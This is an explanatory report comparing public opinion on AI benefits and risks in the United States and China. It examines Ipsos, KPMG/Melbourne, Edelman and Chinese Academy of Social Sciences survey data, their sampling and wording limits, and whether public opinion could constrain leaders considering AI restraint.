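# Public opinion on AI risk in the United States and China compared

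## What the surveys measure and when opinion can bind a leader

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) differs sharply between the United States and China. When the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 47 countries in 2025, 69% of respondents in China said that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. The Star's *The East-West AI divide*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports both figures and similar disparities in other polls. The 34-point difference is an example of an optimism gap, which is the percentage of Chinese respondents who give the favourable answer to a question minus the percentage of American respondents who do.

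The gap matters politically because some researchers and politicians want governments to practise restraint, which means slowing, limiting or forgoing some AI development, alone or by agreement, while a rival could continue. AI risk can mean any harm people expect from AI, from job loss and fraud to human extinction. The KPMG figures do not show which of these harms respondents had in mind, or whether the leader who decides has any reason to care about public opinion. They are therefore not enough to conclude that restraint would help an American president politically and hurt a Chinese leader.

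### Four attitudes behind one percentage

People discussing "optimism about AI" often conflate excitement about AI products, trust in AI, worry about everyday harms, and belief that AI could cause loss of control or extinction. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them.

Excitement about AI is a response to products people can see and use. When the Chinese company ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a program that generates realistic video, Hollywood writers and filmmakers said their jobs were quickly becoming obsolete. In China, The Star reports, many people reacted with pride, and shares in short-video companies rose.

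Trust in AI is a willingness to rely on it, and people can use AI a good deal without trusting it. In February 2026, the polling company YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI, while 58% trusted it little or not at all. Trust in an AI product can also depend on trust in those who regulate or make it. Some Chinese parents told reporters that they let their children use AI toys because they believe the government would not permit anything harmful. Americans who consider who is behind a product think of a company, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

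The everyday harms people worry about are lost jobs, fraud, false information and invaded privacy. In March, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI would probably reduce the number of jobs. Fear of extinction is much less common than worry about everyday harms when pollsters ask the same people about both. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% of Americans were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

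Survey questions about AI can measure very different attitudes. Ipsos regularly surveys people in about thirty countries and asks whether products and services that use AI make them excited. YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". A designer who loves her image generator but fears what AI systems may do in twenty years can consistently answer "excited" and "very concerned", because the questions are about different systems at different times. The American public as a whole shows a similar mix of attitudes. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes Americans as optimistic about scientific advances, though most of them worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

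Even within the last attitude, the wording of a question can move the result a long way:

| Who answered, and when | What they answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, September 2026 (Quinnipiac University) | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| US voters, July 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | Agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% |
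| US registered voters, May–June 2026 (The Argument) | Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The 2023 figure comes from a YouGov poll that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites for comparison, and the lowest comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The dates and populations differ, so question wording cannot explain the whole spread. Still, people can be concerned about an outcome, or want governments to guard against it, while thinking it unlikely.

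A careful questionnaire asks about different effects of AI separately. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, has separate statements on economic growth, unemployment, control and existential threats. The statement on control is that "we risk losing control over our lives" as AI takes over decisions. A respondent could agree because an algorithm rejected her loan application, which has little to do with machines that nobody can switch off.

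### How pollsters compare countries

Survey firms cannot interview a whole country, so they question a sample. The best kind is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. AI research usually relies on a cheaper kind, drawn from an online panel, which is a pool of people who have signed up to answer internet surveys. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, examined a database of public opinion studies on AI and found that 91% were online. Only 18% used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online without trying to make the sample resemble the population.

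Pew Research Center (2026) surveys Americans through a standing panel, which it recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses rather than letting anyone join. Its study of AI attitudes in 25 countries, which did not include China, used nationally representative surveys of 28,333 adults outside the United States. Comparisons that include China mostly use online panels, whose Chinese members tend to be more urban, better educated and better off than the country as a whole.

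Pollsters try to correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily than others. If graduates make up 60% of a sample but 30% of the population, each graduate counts as half a person (30/60) and everyone else as 1.75 people (70/40). With 80% of the graduates and 50% of the others excited about AI, the raw result would be 68% and the weighted result 59%. CBS News (2026) weighted its May 2026 poll of 2,064 American adults by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote, and reported a margin of error of plus or minus 2.7 points.

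Weighting by education won't reveal whether graduates who join internet panels like technology more than graduates who don't, a limit that matters for China. The margin of error doesn't account for such a difference either, since it covers only random sampling error. Gallup (2026) warns readers of its own polls that question wording and practical difficulties can add further error or bias.

Translation is one difficulty in comparing the surveys. An English speaker who is "concerned" about AI may be worried by it or may just care about it. Chinese has separate everyday words for these meanings, *danxin* (worry) and *guanxin* (care about), and a translator must pick one. Survey teams often have a second translator put the text back into the original language, then compare the two versions. This catches gross errors but cannot guarantee that "very worried" is equally strong in both languages.

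Some people agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads to them, whether it says AI is exciting or frightening. If this habit is more common in one country, part of an optimism gap measured with agree-or-disagree items reflects the habit rather than optimism. One remedy is to make people choose between two sides. The questionnaire in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to human society, on a scale from one to seven, which leaves no statement to agree with. But it also asks how far people agree that AI requires regulation, and the habit can still inflate support there. A reader can also check whether the country that agrees most with the hopeful statements agrees most with the gloomy ones too.

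None of this addresses preference falsification, which means misstating one's view because the true one seems risky or unwelcome. Even a sincere favourable answer can be hard to interpret. An essay in the magazine Asterisk accepts that Chinese enthusiasm for AI seems real, but argues that an outsider may be unable to tell hope from fear among people who remember how many workers lost their jobs in the 1990s. A clerk who rushes to learn AI tools because she expects to lose her job otherwise would look like an enthusiast to a pollster.

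### When opinion binds a leader

Public opinion binds a leader on AI restraint when people have a preference about it, give that preference weight when they judge a leader or vote (its salience), would keep it whatever the rival country does, and can punish a leader who ignores it. If any of these conditions fails, the leader has room to act as he likes, whatever percentage a poll reports.

Public opinion can bind a leader only if it includes a preference about policy. People who fear AI might want a pause, more safety research, or their own country to get there first. Quinnipiac came closer to measuring a policy preference when it asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 86% of Americans were in favour. But the drawback in that question was delay, and people might object more to falling behind China.

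American worry about AI looks weakest when voters rank it against other issues. In the poll by The Argument, 27% of registered voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters in the November 2026 midterm elections named the economy as the top issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Lists of this kind understate concern about AI somewhat, since a voter who fears automation may well answer "the economy". Instead of offering a fixed list, Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words.

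AI may not remain a low priority for voters. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares it with abortion, where polls showed that ending the constitutional right was unpopular but did not show how badly Republicans would suffer in the 2022 elections after the Supreme Court ended it.

The rival matters because many people's support for restraint may be conditional on the rival accepting the same limits and others being able to verify that it keeps to them. A leader can resist a conditional demand by arguing that the rival has not met the conditions. Research on war suggests that publics do reason this way. *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks 2013) described a hypothetical country to British and American respondents and varied whether it was a democracy. People were markedly less willing to attack a democracy than an otherwise identical autocracy.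 Their support for restraint depended on who the rival was, and for Americans considering restraint on AI, the rival is China, an autocracy.

The best evidence that politicians fear punishment also comes from military policy. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, presented members of the Israeli parliament with a crisis and randomly varied the information they gave about public opinion. The members were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they expected defying the public to do them serious political harm. (Audience costs, the disapproval a leader suffers for making a threat or commitment and then backing down, are a narrower kind of punishment.) This finding may not carry over to AI. Security has long dominated Israeli politics, and voters there know roughly what each party stands for. Americans have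 little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to an AP-NORC poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which makes it hard for them to punish one party's AI policy by voting for the other.

### Constraining and freeing

Public opinion constrains a leader when the public would punish a choice the leader would otherwise make. The public could punish restraint, as with an Israeli legislator who wants to hold fire while the public wants a strike, or a president who paused AI development while voters cared above all about beating China. It could also punish racing, meaning pressing ahead to match or outrun a rival. This might happen as in Jain's abortion comparison, where a party carries on with something unpopular, suffers little for it at first, and loses votes when the consequences arrive.

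Opinion leaves a leader free to show restraint when the public at home would not punish it, or would reward it. If only 6% of voters rank AI among their top issues, a president who quietly delayed a military AI programme would probably lose few votes over it. The case of Chinese parents and AI toys is an example of a reward, because strict rules have earned the government some public confidence. But those rules limit products, and it is much less clear that Chinese citizens would reward their leaders for conceding an advantage to the United States.

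Public opinion can constrain or help a leader, depending on what the leader wants to do. Strong public support for slowing AI would make it politically harder for a president to race and easier to stop.

How a leader is penalized for going against public opinion depends on the political system. American presidents face voters on a fixed schedule. Those in a second term cannot run again, but their party's members of Congress still have to. In this system, the penalty depends on how many people would change their vote.

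China's leaders face no competitive election, but the Communist Party leadership watches opinion for signs of unrest and can shape what people hear about AI through state media. In January 2026 the state news agency announced that the government would soon publish a plan on AI and employment, and President Xi Jinping has warned the party's leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control". It is hard to tell from outside whether public worry prompted these steps. A national approval figure is a poor guide to what such a leadership fears. It may worry more about a few thousand taxi drivers in one city who lose their fares to driverless cars and can gather on the same street than about millions of mildly anxious people who stay at home.

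## The Ipsos AI Monitor from 2022 to 2026

The AI Monitor is an annual survey of attitudes to AI by the polling company Ipsos. For the 2026 wave, Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults online in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April, including about 1,000 each in mainland China and the United States. Ipsos considers a sample of that size accurate to within 3.5 percentage points. Because both samples contain error, a difference of up to about 5 points between them could be due to chance (3.5 × √2 ≈ 5).

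| Answer in the 2026 wave | China | United States | China minus US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 85% | 38% | +47 |
| AI products and services make me excited | 83% | 33% | +50 |
| AI products and services make me nervous | 40% | 64% | −24 |
| AI will make the national economy better | 77% | 24% | +53 |
| AI will make the job market better | 55% | 18% | +37 |

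Neither chance nor a habit of agreeing with almost any statement can explain any of these differences. Chinese respondents with that habit would also have agreed that AI makes them nervous, and most did not. In an earlier wave, Ipsos (2024) found that 59% of them disagreed. The habit may matter more in India, where Ipsos (2025) found 65% excited and 65% nervous. On the two questions about the economy and the job market, respondents choose between better, worse and the same instead of agreeing with a statement, and the gap on the economy is the widest in the table.

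Still, at least 23% of Chinese respondents must have said they were both excited and nervous, because the two shares add up to 123%. The American shares add up to 97%, so perhaps no American respondent felt both.

### Optimism about the country

Excitement about AI products is about as common in China as in some other Asian countries. In 2024, 80% of Chinese respondents were excited about them, compared with 76% in both Indonesia and Thailand. China stood out more for its optimism about the economy. That year 72% of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve their country's economy, and Indonesia came second with 54%.

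Chinese respondents also differ from Americans most when the question is about the nation. In 2024 Ipsos asked whether AI would make seven things better or worse over the next three to five years. The optimism gap between the two countries was 48 points for the national economy. For the other six it ranged from 23 points (the job market) to 32 (entertainment, and the time it takes to get things done), with health, disinformation and the respondent's own job in between.

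This could be sincere, but someone afraid of sounding disloyal would also have more reason to answer this question positively than any other. A result from the first wave raises the same doubt. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports whether people expected AI to improve various parts of life for themselves and their families, including "freedom/legal rights". In both China and Saudi Arabia, 75% expected an improvement, the highest share in the survey, compared with an average of 37% across the 28 countries and 16% in the United States. Respondents may have been thinking of something harmless, such as quicker legal advice, but complaining about one's rights can be risky in both China and Saudi Arabia.

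The economic answers also affect how to read the excitement. Ipsos found in 2025 that the countries most excited about AI products tend to be those that most expect AI to help their economies. If that link holds for individuals in China, "excited" is partly a statement about growth, and a government that slowed AI down would be asking people to give up something they are counting on. (A pattern across countries need not hold among the people within one, so this is only a possibility.)

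According to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, Americans were more likely than people in any other country surveyed in 2026 to think AI would make their country's economy worse. They also ranked first in 2024, though only 33% of them held this view that year. Another 24% expected AI to improve the economy, and the rest expected no change or didn't know.

### Whose job will go

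The Chinese public is more hopeful about the job market than the American public, but Chinese workers more often expect AI to take their own jobs. In 2026, 52% of Chinese workers thought it likely that AI would replace their current job within five years, compared with 25% of American workers.

Both Chinese figures have been rising. Between 2024 and 2026 the share expecting a better job market went from 44% to 55%, and the share of workers expecting replacement went from 43% to 52%. The American share expecting replacement hardly moved, from 24% to 25%. (The 2024 report prints 52% for the United States, but that is a mistake. All five of the 2024 figures in the American row are the same as those for a different question, on whether AI would change how people do their jobs. The 2026 report gives 24% for that year.)

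The 2024 wave may help explain how workers can expect AI to replace them and still look forward to it. Ipsos also asked people with a job whether AI would make that job better or worse. In China, 62% said better and 6% said worse, while 43% thought AI would probably replace the job altogether. If the same workers answered both questions, at most 6 of those 43 percentage points were people who expected their job to get worse. At least 37 points were people who expected it to improve or stay the same, or didn't know.

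Taken literally, the Chinese answers are hard to reconcile, since a job that AI has taken over has not improved for the person who used to do it. Perhaps many Chinese respondents understood "replace" as AI doing the tedious parts of their work, or expected to move on to something better. The American answers are easier to reconcile, with 19% expecting a worse job and 24% expecting replacement. "Replace" may mean different things to respondents in the two countries, so the difference between 52% and 25% is poor evidence that Chinese workers are twice as afraid of unemployment.

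The Chinese figure should also be taken seriously, because Chinese respondents already had doubts about work in the first wave, when they were enthusiastic about nearly everything else. In that survey, 93% expected AI to improve transport and the same share expected it to improve their homes. Only 48% expected it to improve employment, about the same as the 47% average across all countries.

Americans worry more about other people's jobs than about their own. Ipsos notes that many of them expect AI to harm the job market, while American workers are less likely than workers across the survey to expect AI to replace them personally. The contrast is starker over a longer period. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes a Pew Research Center survey in which 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer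 jobs over the next 20 years and only 5% expected more.

These patterns matter for how public opinion might constrain a leader. An American who thinks AI will ruin the job market but not affect her own job has a view about national policy but little personal stake in it. A Chinese worker who expects to lose his job to AI but find a better one has a large personal stake and no complaint yet. His approval of AI may not last if he doesn't find that better job.

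### Use without full trust

In the 2026 wave, 79% of Chinese respondents and 49% of Americans said they use AI tools without always trusting them. The gap probably reflects wider use of AI in China more than greater distrust, because the statement applies only to people who both use AI and have some doubts about it. It leaves out people who distrust AI and don't use it.

Nearly four in five Chinese respondents have reservations about the AI tools they use, so blind faith does not explain Chinese enthusiasm. Chinese opinion was also mixed in 2024, when 66% of respondents trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data and 24% did not. In the United States, 33% trusted companies to do so. More respondents in both countries trusted AI not to discriminate, 76% in China and 41% in the United States.

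Familiarity may account for some of the difference in tone. In 2024, 72% of Chinese respondents and 68% of Americans said they had a good understanding of AI. But 81% of the Chinese respondents said they knew which products and services use AI, compared with 39% of the Americans. The two groups may in effect be answering different questions when Ipsos asks about "products and services using artificial intelligence", with many Chinese respondents thinking of specific apps they use and many Americans judging something much vaguer.

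### China and the United States since 2022

Ipsos has not published a complete Chinese series. The first wave, with interviews in November and December 2021, included China, but the 2023 wave did not. Ipsos's 2025 report covers 30 countries but not China. According to a footnote in Stanford HAI's chapter, Ipsos supplied Chinese data for that year that may not appear in its published reports.

| Wave | More benefits than drawbacks: China | More benefits than drawbacks: US | Nervous: China | Nervous: US |
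|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 78% | 35% | 30% | 52% |
| 2023 | not surveyed | 37% | not surveyed | 63% |
| 2024 | 83% | 39% | 34% | 64% |
| 2025 | about 87% | 42% | below 50% | 64% |
| 2026 | 85% | 38% | 40% | 64% |

The Chinese figure of about 87% for 2025 is the 78% from the first wave plus the nine-point rise since 2022 that Stanford HAI reports. It calls for a little caution because Stanford gives a worldwide average of 59% for this question in 2025, while Ipsos gives 56%. Adding China to the other 30 countries would raise the average only to about 57%, so the two sets of figures must also differ in some other way. On excitement and nervousness, the chapter's text reports only that China and Indonesia were the most excited countries and that fewer than half of respondents in each were nervous.

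The optimism gap on benefits was 43 points in the first wave, 44 in 2024, about 45 in 2025 and 47 in 2026. Given the precision of the samples, these differences are too small to show a real change. Americans were already unconvinced in the first interviews, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, so the gap cannot have begun as a reaction to ChatGPT and its rivals, or to anything else American AI companies have done since.

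Nervousness did rise in both countries. In the United States it rose from 52% in the first wave to 63% in 2023, with ChatGPT appearing between the two surveys, and it has stayed at 63% or 64% since. In China it rose more gradually, from 30% in the first wave to 34% in 2024 and 40% in 2026. China's ten-point rise is too large to be chance, and the six points since 2024 are probably more than chance too.

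It is less certain that the two countries are converging. The difference in nervousness shrank from 30 points in 2024 to 24 in 2026, but that comparison draws on four samples, and sampling error alone could produce a change of up to about 7 points. Chinese excitement has not fallen as nervousness has grown. It was 80% in 2024 and 83% in 2026. American excitement was 36% in 2023, 34% in 2024, 38% in 2025 and 33% in 2026. (Ipsos did not ask about excitement in the first wave.) A growing number of Chinese respondents seem to be both nervous and excited.

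### Who answers in China

Ipsos describes the Monitor's Chinese sample as more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population, as is usual for online panels in China. It advises readers to treat the Chinese results as the views of the more "connected" part of the population, but says the American sample can be considered representative of adults under 75.

How much could this matter? Suppose that people of the kind Ipsos reaches make up a fraction *p* of Chinese adults, and that 85% of them think AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Among everyone else, suppose the share is *q* percent. The figure for the whole country is then:

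85*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)

In the worst case, nobody outside the sampled kind gives the favourable answer (*q* = 0). The Chinese figure would then fall to the American 38% if *p* were 38 ÷ 85, or about 0.45. Sampling could therefore account for the whole gap only if the kind of person Ipsos reaches made up no more than about 45% of Chinese adults.

Whether *p* is above 45% depends on which characteristic makes people enthusiastic. Most people in China live in towns and cities, so *p* is above 45% if the characteristic is city life. Far fewer than half have a university degree, so *p* could be well under 45% if the characteristic is education, and the gap would then survive only because *q* = 0 is so implausible. With *q* at 20%, about half the American level, China would fall behind only if *p* were below 28%. With *q* at 38% or more, China could not fall behind whatever the value of *p*.

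The same worst case gives thresholds of 40% for excitement, 33% for the job market and 31% for the economy. If all Chinese people unlike those sampled were nervous and *p* were 60%, the Chinese figure for nervousness would match the American 64%. The claim that the Chinese are less nervous than Americans is therefore easier to doubt than the claim that they are more hopeful.

Ipsos's own data suggest that the true *q* is well above zero. Averaged over the 28 countries in the first wave, 59% of people with a high level of education thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 45% of those with a low level. The difference by income was 7 points. If the education difference in China is also 14 points and the sample consisted entirely of highly educated people, about 71% of those with little education would see more benefits than drawbacks, and the national figure would be between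 71% and 85%. This is still a guess, because the less educated people in the survey had joined an online panel, and people who would never join one might think differently.

Results from other countries in the Monitor also suggest that a connected sample does not produce enthusiasm by itself. Ipsos gives the same warning about its 2024 sample in Ireland, where 67% said AI made them nervous, more than in any other country surveyed. In South Korea, where Ipsos considers its sample representative, 73% were excited about AI.

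The American results in Stanford HAI's chapter include a Pew survey of people who publish or present at AI conferences. Of these experts, 69% expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy over the next 20 years, compared with 21% of American adults. This 48-point gap within one country is almost as wide as the 53-point gap between the Chinese and American publics in the Monitor. The choice of whom to survey can evidently change a result by that much, which is a reason for more caution about the Monitor's comparison. But most people on a Chinese online panel are not AI researchers, and the education figures are a better guide to how far the panel's members differ from the wider Chinese public.

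The calculation also assumes that respondents answered honestly and that they think like similar people who never joined a panel.

### Disclosure and loss of control

In 2026, 86% of Chinese respondents and 82% of Americans thought that companies should have to disclose their use of AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People can evidently like AI products and still want rules for them.

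However, a disclosure rule is much weaker than a restraint on AI. People can support it without giving anything up, because labelling an advertisement as AI-generated doesn't put their country at a disadvantage against a rival. Americans are also more divided on regulation in general. In a survey of all 50 states by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, which Stanford HAI includes in its chapter, 41% of respondents thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and about a third weren't sure. Stanford's chart of how far people trust their own government to regulate AI ranks the United States last, at 31%, and has no figure for China.

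No question in the Monitor measures concern about losing control of AI. The main statements are about products and services, and in the first wave Ipsos introduced them by describing AI as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence". Respondents say how those products make them feel, or what AI will do to their jobs, their health or the economy within a few years. The closest question to one about danger is on nervousness, and it doesn't separate fear of a leaked address from fear of losing control of AI.

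Ipsos nevertheless partly attributes American negativity to many people's feeling that AI poses a risk "to humanity as a whole". Other polls, including those by YouGov and Quinnipiac, have found such fears among Americans. The Monitor cannot confirm this explanation or show whether Chinese respondents share the fear. The 85% in China who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products may include many people who would want their government to stop a system it could not control.

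## Trust and workplace surveys, and what a favourable answer means

The widely quoted finding that 69% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans think AI's benefits outweigh its risks comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study that KPMG helped to fund. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, including a little over 1,000 each in mainland China and the United States.

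The researchers asked people how the benefits of AI compare to the risks "for you personally". They randomly gave each person one of four subjects: AI that generates text and images, AI that helps doctors diagnose patients, AI that helps employers choose staff, or AI in general. Most respondents were therefore not judging AI as a whole, and none of the four subjects is likely to bring extinction or loss of control to mind.

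The 69% also includes everyone who thought the benefits only slightly outweigh the risks. The percentages come from a seven-point scale, on which 4 means the benefits and risks are balanced and 5 means the benefits are slightly greater. The average Chinese answer was 5.1, which is mildly favourable, and the average American answer was 3.7, just below neutral.

| Average score | Scale | China | United States |
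|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits compared with risks | 1–7 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Willingness to trust AI | 1–7 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| AI systems are trustworthy | 1–7 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Current laws and safeguards are adequate | 1–7 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Expected benefits | 1–5 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Concern about risks | 1–5 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Trust here means being willing to rely on an AI system's output and to share personal information with it. By this definition, 68% of Chinese respondents and 41% of American respondents trusted AI systems.

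The two publics differ more about AI's benefits than about its dangers. In China, 67% were at least moderately concerned about the risks the researchers listed, which was the lowest share in any country surveyed but still a majority. Job loss ranked first or tied for first among concerns in China, while people in almost every other country worried most about cybersecurity or the loss of human contact.

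Of the four seven-point measures, the gap is widest on safeguards. Across all the countries, people who thought the rules adequate also tended to trust AI (the correlation is 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match). Some Chinese respondents may be expressing trust in the state rather than in AI, because they believe the state already controls it, like the parents in The Star's article who relied on the government to keep AI toys safe. Some might also call Chinese law adequate out of caution.

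### What the statistical controls can show

The Melbourne study's Chinese sample is unrepresentative in the way online panels in China usually are. University graduates made up 76% of it, compared with 56% of the American sample. People over 65 made up 10%, when a representative share would have been 17%, and the sample was more urban than the country as a whole.

Gillespie and colleagues therefore checked whether the differences between countries remained after controlling for age and education. In effect, this compares Chinese and American respondents of the same age and schooling. The differences remained, so the surplus of graduates among the Chinese respondents does not explain the gap by itself.

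The check is limited because only about 250 people in the Chinese sample had no degree, and all of them had joined an online panel. It also left out income and city life. Income and training in AI had the strongest effects on attitudes of the personal characteristics the researchers examined. Across the whole survey, 69% of people with high incomes thought AI regulation sufficient, compared with 28% of those with low incomes. That gap is about as wide as the one between China (69%) and the United States (29%) on the same measure. However, respondents placed themselves on the income scale, and the income groups mix people from all 47 countries, so the comparison cannot show how much of the national gap is due to income.

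### Attitudes at work and over time

The researchers had also surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By the later survey, the share of American employees using AI at work at least occasionally had risen from 37% to 66%, but their average trust in it at work had barely changed, from 4.1 to 4.2 out of 7. In China, where 89% of employees already used it in 2022, use rose to 93% and trust fell from 5.5 to 5.2. American wariness is hard to attribute to inexperience, since many more employees were using AI but average trust stayed about the same.

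Chinese and American respondents were equally worried about AI in 2022, averaging 2.6 out of 5. By the later survey the American average had risen to 3.0 and the Chinese average had fallen to 2.4, making China the only one of the 17 countries where worry fell. Yet the belief that benefits outweigh risks weakened slightly in both countries. Ipsos, by contrast, found Americans far more nervous than the Chinese as early as 2021, and has recorded rising nervousness in China since. The surveys all show a more favourable public in China, but they differ on whether worry there is rising or falling.

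Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) has since repeated the 69% figure and suggested practical benefits, stronger legal safeguards and familiarity with rapid change as reasons for the optimism. Pollsters in China may increasingly be questioning people who have already heard what the Chinese public reportedly thinks about AI.

### Edelman's two figures for China

The gap is wider still in polls by Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust in institutions every year. Edelman (2025) questioned 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025 and found that 87% in China and 32% in the United States trusted AI, meaning that they chose one of the top four points on a nine-point scale. But Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), published about two months earlier, gives 72% for China and the same 32% for the United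 States.

A 15-point difference is much too large to be due to chance in samples of a thousand or more. Different wording is a possible explanation but not a very likely one, because it would have had to change the Chinese answers a lot while leaving the American ones unchanged.

The remaining possible explanations are the date and the sample. Edelman interviewed people for its 2024 survey in November 2023, so it probably did the 2025 interviews in late 2024, about a year before the October poll. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones, and national pride may have increased trust. The Melbourne survey, from the winter of 2024–25, also found a figure close to 72%, at 68%, although it measured trust differently.

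However, Edelman's own figure for November 2023 was about 78%. If all three figures are right, Chinese trust fell by 6 points in a year and then rose by 15. Ipsos found that the share of Chinese respondents who see more benefits than drawbacks rose by only about 4 points between 2024 and 2025. The date is the most likely explanation for most of the difference, but a change in which panel members answered could explain some of it. Chinese trust was still at least 40 points higher than American trust every time.

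More people also trust AI than are enthusiastic about it. When Edelman asked the same people in October how they felt about its growing use, 54% of Chinese respondents and 17% of Americans chose "enthusiastic" or "passionate". At least a third of the Chinese sample must therefore have trusted AI without being enthusiastic. Edelman describes 10% of the Chinese and 49% of the Americans as rejecting AI, but this includes anyone who chose "hesitant", which is much milder than rejection.

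Edelman also made people choose between two opposite predictions, which removes the temptation to agree with everything:

| Prediction chosen | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI will help solve energy and climate problems | 76% | 50% |
| AI will improve most people's work lives | 71% | 40% |
| AI will lift people out of poverty | 73% | 33% |
| "People like me" will gain greatly from AI | 74% | 46% |

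The optimism gap on these questions is 26 to 40 points, compared with 55 points on trust. Rating scales may exaggerate the difference between the two countries, but most of it remains on questions that don't use them.

### Chinese surveys and the fear of losing work

Results about jobs are much less consistent. The lowest figure comes from a 2026 University College London survey, in which fewer than 10% of Chinese respondents reportedly feared for their job prospects. *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (Wei, 2026), by a former correspondent for Chinese state television, links to a news report that less than 10% of the Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs. But it also cites a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people in which 39% were concerned about AI displacing jobs, compared with about 61% earlier. The most common concern, at 46%, was that people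 who rely on AI too much will lose their abilities.

A result below 10% is very hard to reconcile with 39%, or with the 52% of Chinese workers who told Ipsos that AI would probably replace their current job. Respondents behind the low figure may have been choosing their single greatest fear, or talking about their own prospects over the next year. Unless we know the exact question, the figure is poor evidence that Chinese workers feel safe.

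Surveys by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, offer a better check on the foreign surveys. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*, compare the academy's surveys of 4,000 urban internet users in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. The academy chose 20 cities of different sizes to represent 287 cities with 560 million inhabitants, then matched the respondents to each city's population. The results do not cover rural areas.

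Respondents said how much they agreed with various statements, and the researchers converted the answers into scores out of 100. Agreement with "I am optimistic about AI" fell between the surveys, while agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points. More people felt anxious about not keeping up with technology, especially those over 35 and those without a degree. Belief that China's AI is among the best in the world fell from about 70 points to about 60.

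The statement "I worry AI may replace my job" scored about 45 in 2023. This score is the average level of agreement, not the percentage of people who were worried. A neutral answer would score 50 or 60, depending on the conversion, so the average respondent leaned slightly towards disagreeing.

Yang and Zhang say that the public has become calmer and more rational, and that the state must pay attention to how opinion affects AI's development. Their results are valuable partly because a state academy has little reason to invent a decline in optimism. This decline doesn't contradict the rise in trust that Edelman recorded from November 2023 to October 2025, because the second survey came before that rise. Chinese opinion may have become less favourable and then recovered.

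### Enthusiasm or fear of missing the last bus

Zilan Qian's 2026 essay in Asterisk, about how hard it is to tell Chinese hope about AI from fear, focuses on the anxiety about keeping up. Qian finds genuine enthusiasm most likely among people who benefited from earlier changes. But people may also answer favourably because they believe that AI is inevitable and that anyone who misses out on it will suffer.

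The belief has its roots in the 1990s. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers in China's state sector had lost their jobs, while people in the southern export regions were quickly getting richer. Many concluded that those left behind had been too lazy or too slow, and official language encouraged the idea that history waits for nobody. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush at each new opportunity because there may not be another. Qian sees the same rush in the crowds who once learned English in stadiums and in the more than 250,000 people who paid for basic AI courses in 2023.

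If this is right, someone may say that AI has more benefits than drawbacks for the same reason people once called learning English beneficial, which is that it seemed necessary for having a future. "Trust" is also ambiguous, since it could mean trusting AI's answers or trusting that AI will bring opportunities one must not miss. Qian adds that people may approve of AI for the country's sake while expecting to suffer from it themselves, much as some Chinese economists describe the layoffs as necessary surgery.

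In Edelman's October poll, 85% of the Chinese respondents who trusted AI also agreed that generative AI "is being forced upon me". Since 87% of the Chinese sample trusted AI, about 74% of the whole sample both trusted it and felt generative AI was being forced on them, compared with about 15% in the United States.

Some Chinese respondents may tend to agree with most things. On similar nine-point scales, 83% of them trusted chief executives to tell the truth about AI and 84% trusted online personalities who cover technology, compared with 27% of Americans for each. But a habit of giving high ratings would also inflate the 87% who trust AI, so anyone who dismisses the reported feeling of compulsion for this reason must also doubt the reported trust.

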